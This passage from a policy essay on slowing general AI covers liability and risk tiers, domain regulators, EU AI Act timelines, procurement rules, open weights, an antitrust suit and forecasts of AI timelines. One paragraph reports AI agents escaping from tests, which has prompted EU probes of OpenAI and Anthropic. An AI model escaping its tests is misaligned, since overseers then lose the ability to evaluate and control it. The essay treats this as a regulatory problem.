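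This incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay, because the owners lose no more once the company is bankrupt, however large the disaster. Aguirre would add personal liability for grossly negligent executives, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. He concedes that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and would use it mainly until regulators could apply the following tiers.

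| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and capability | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one, such as AlphaFold | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two, such as a driverless car | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guarantees of safety and control, including a kill switch nobody can remove |
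| RT-4 | Above either computation cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

When Aguirre wrote this, nobody had built the systems that the top tiers were meant for. The leading agents of December 2026 are certainly general, and there is a good case that they are also strong in the other two properties. A government that adopted the tiers now would have to decide whether to withdraw products that people already use, which is much harder politically than refusing permission for new ones.

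### Fields with a regulator and fields without one

The licensing version needs far fewer new laws and institutions, at least on the roads and in medicine. California's DMV closed the state's freeways to Waymo one day after the last of a series of incidents, without needing a new law or another country's consent. This is a strong reply to the objection that nobody can enforce a narrow-first order without a global agreement.

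Such regulators control something the AI system needs, such as public roads or a pharmacy's acceptance of its prescriptions, so their power doesn't depend on where the company trained the model. A state also loses fairly little by refusing. If it keeps out a robotaxi, it gives up some convenient journeys and perhaps some safety, but it doesn't fall behind a military rival.

In other fields, there may be no regulator that could refuse to approve a general system. No agency licenses programmers or office assistants, so none has a standard that an AI agent would have to meet to do their work. The same is true of AI research, where a general system could do most to speed up the development of its successors. Governments could create regulators for these fields, or use strict liability instead to make companies cautious. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic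 about both domestic regulation and international restraint, though less so about domestic regulation.

### The EU AI Act's two tracks

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI by use and by model. The European Commission lists the "high-risk" uses, which include scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing credit and examining visa applications. Before selling a system for one of these uses, a company will have to assess its risks, use good data, document how it works, keep logs and arrange for human oversight. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. If a model is capable or widespread enough to pose "systemic" risks, its developer must assess and reduce them.

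The track that most resembles a domain gate is the one that doesn't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed it. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and its page on the Act.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as social scoring | Eight in force since February 2025; a ninth, on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material, since 2 December 2026 |
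| General-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a machine | In force since August 2026; some older systems had until 2 December to make AI-generated content identifiable |
| High-risk uses in listed areas | Not in force until 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Not in force until 2 August 2028 |

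If the imaginary clinic were in Europe, its model's developer would already have to follow the Act's general-purpose rules. Its prescription system would probably count as a medical device. Medical-device law already applies to such systems, but the Act's product rules will not apply until 2028. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* adds that the law for a sector such as medical devices can take precedence over the Act where it has similar requirements for AI.

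Even in full force, the Act would not create a narrow-first order. Its high-risk rules require human oversight and include no test that a system could pass to be allowed to act alone. A company doesn't need permission to release a general model, though the Commission's AI Office can intervene afterwards. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

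These powers are likely to be seriously tried for the first time over AI agents' escapes from tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December. The outcome is uncertain because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

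### What public buyers can require

A government can apply the preference version to its own purchasing without regulating anyone else. The most developed proposal is the parsimony rule that Relins and Birks recommend. The rule would treat a product as general if a general model performs any step in it, even if that step only extracts a name from a form for a narrow program to use.

The weak point is the exception for cases where no narrow tool is viable. Relins and Birks accept prohibitive cost as grounds for an exception, and a general model will nearly always look cheaper because applying it to a new task may only require writing a prompt. Suppose a narrow tool for sorting reports costs £430,000 to build, and a police force can get a general model to do the job for £20,000 a year. The force could honestly record that the narrow tool was too expensive. If all 43 territorial forces in England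 and Wales shared the cost, each would pay £10,000. A purchasing rule therefore needs a central buyer. Without one, agencies will comply mainly by documenting why they qualify for the exception.

Purchasing rules also don't cover tools that staff use without the agency buying them. Relins and Birks note that staff in public services have adopted general AI on their own initiative as much as through official programmes. An officer can paste a case file into a free chatbot, for example, without any tender taking place. Public buyers can still influence the market for specialised tools, particularly in policing, where they are almost the only customers, but they have much less influence over companies that sell general models to a billion people.

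### Rivals, published weights and competition law

A company that holds back general AI loses customers to one that doesn't, and governments similarly worry about falling behind each other. Under Aguirre's plan, the United States could therefore lift its pause if other countries refused to follow. That makes the pause easier to agree to but also easier to end. The chip supply chain gives the United States and its allies some influence over other countries, but that influence will weaken as China learns to make leading chips.

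Open-weight models are only months behind the best, which limits how long restraint by the leading companies can last. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a cap on training comes too late. Aguirre's limits on running models wouldn't help much either, because eight H100s run at less than a hundredth of the speed at which reporting begins.

Domain gates hold up better against open-weight models, because a pharmacy can reject a renewal from one as easily as from any other model. Published weights also have one advantage for a regulator, which is that a clinic can keep using the exact version that passed the test, whereas a company that hosts its own model can change it afterward.

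If governments don't act, rival companies could agree to go slower, but competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Anthropic's Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

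The suit is only an allegation, and supporting a slowdown in public is different from agreeing to one. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to worry about shared limits of the kind Altman and Brockman propose. The risk is much smaller when a company delays a model on its own or a government imposes the same rule on everyone. Competition law is therefore mainly an obstacle to the voluntary form of the strict version.

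### How much time is left

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) sharply shortened the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027". All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

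Other researchers expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. Although the two forecasts concern somewhat different events, they have very different implications for a policy that takes years to set up.

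The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main high-risk rules will apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years later. A law proposed today on the same schedule would take full effect in the summer of 2033. On Erdil's median forecast, that would leave about seven years in which the law could ensure that narrow systems came first. If the AI Futures Project is right, the law would arrive more than five years too late. Only emergency measures, such as the pause Aguirre wants from the US government, could then hold back general systems in time.

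Existing regulators can act quickly enough to matter under either forecast, as California's DMV did with Waymo. But none licenses AI research, which the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over first.
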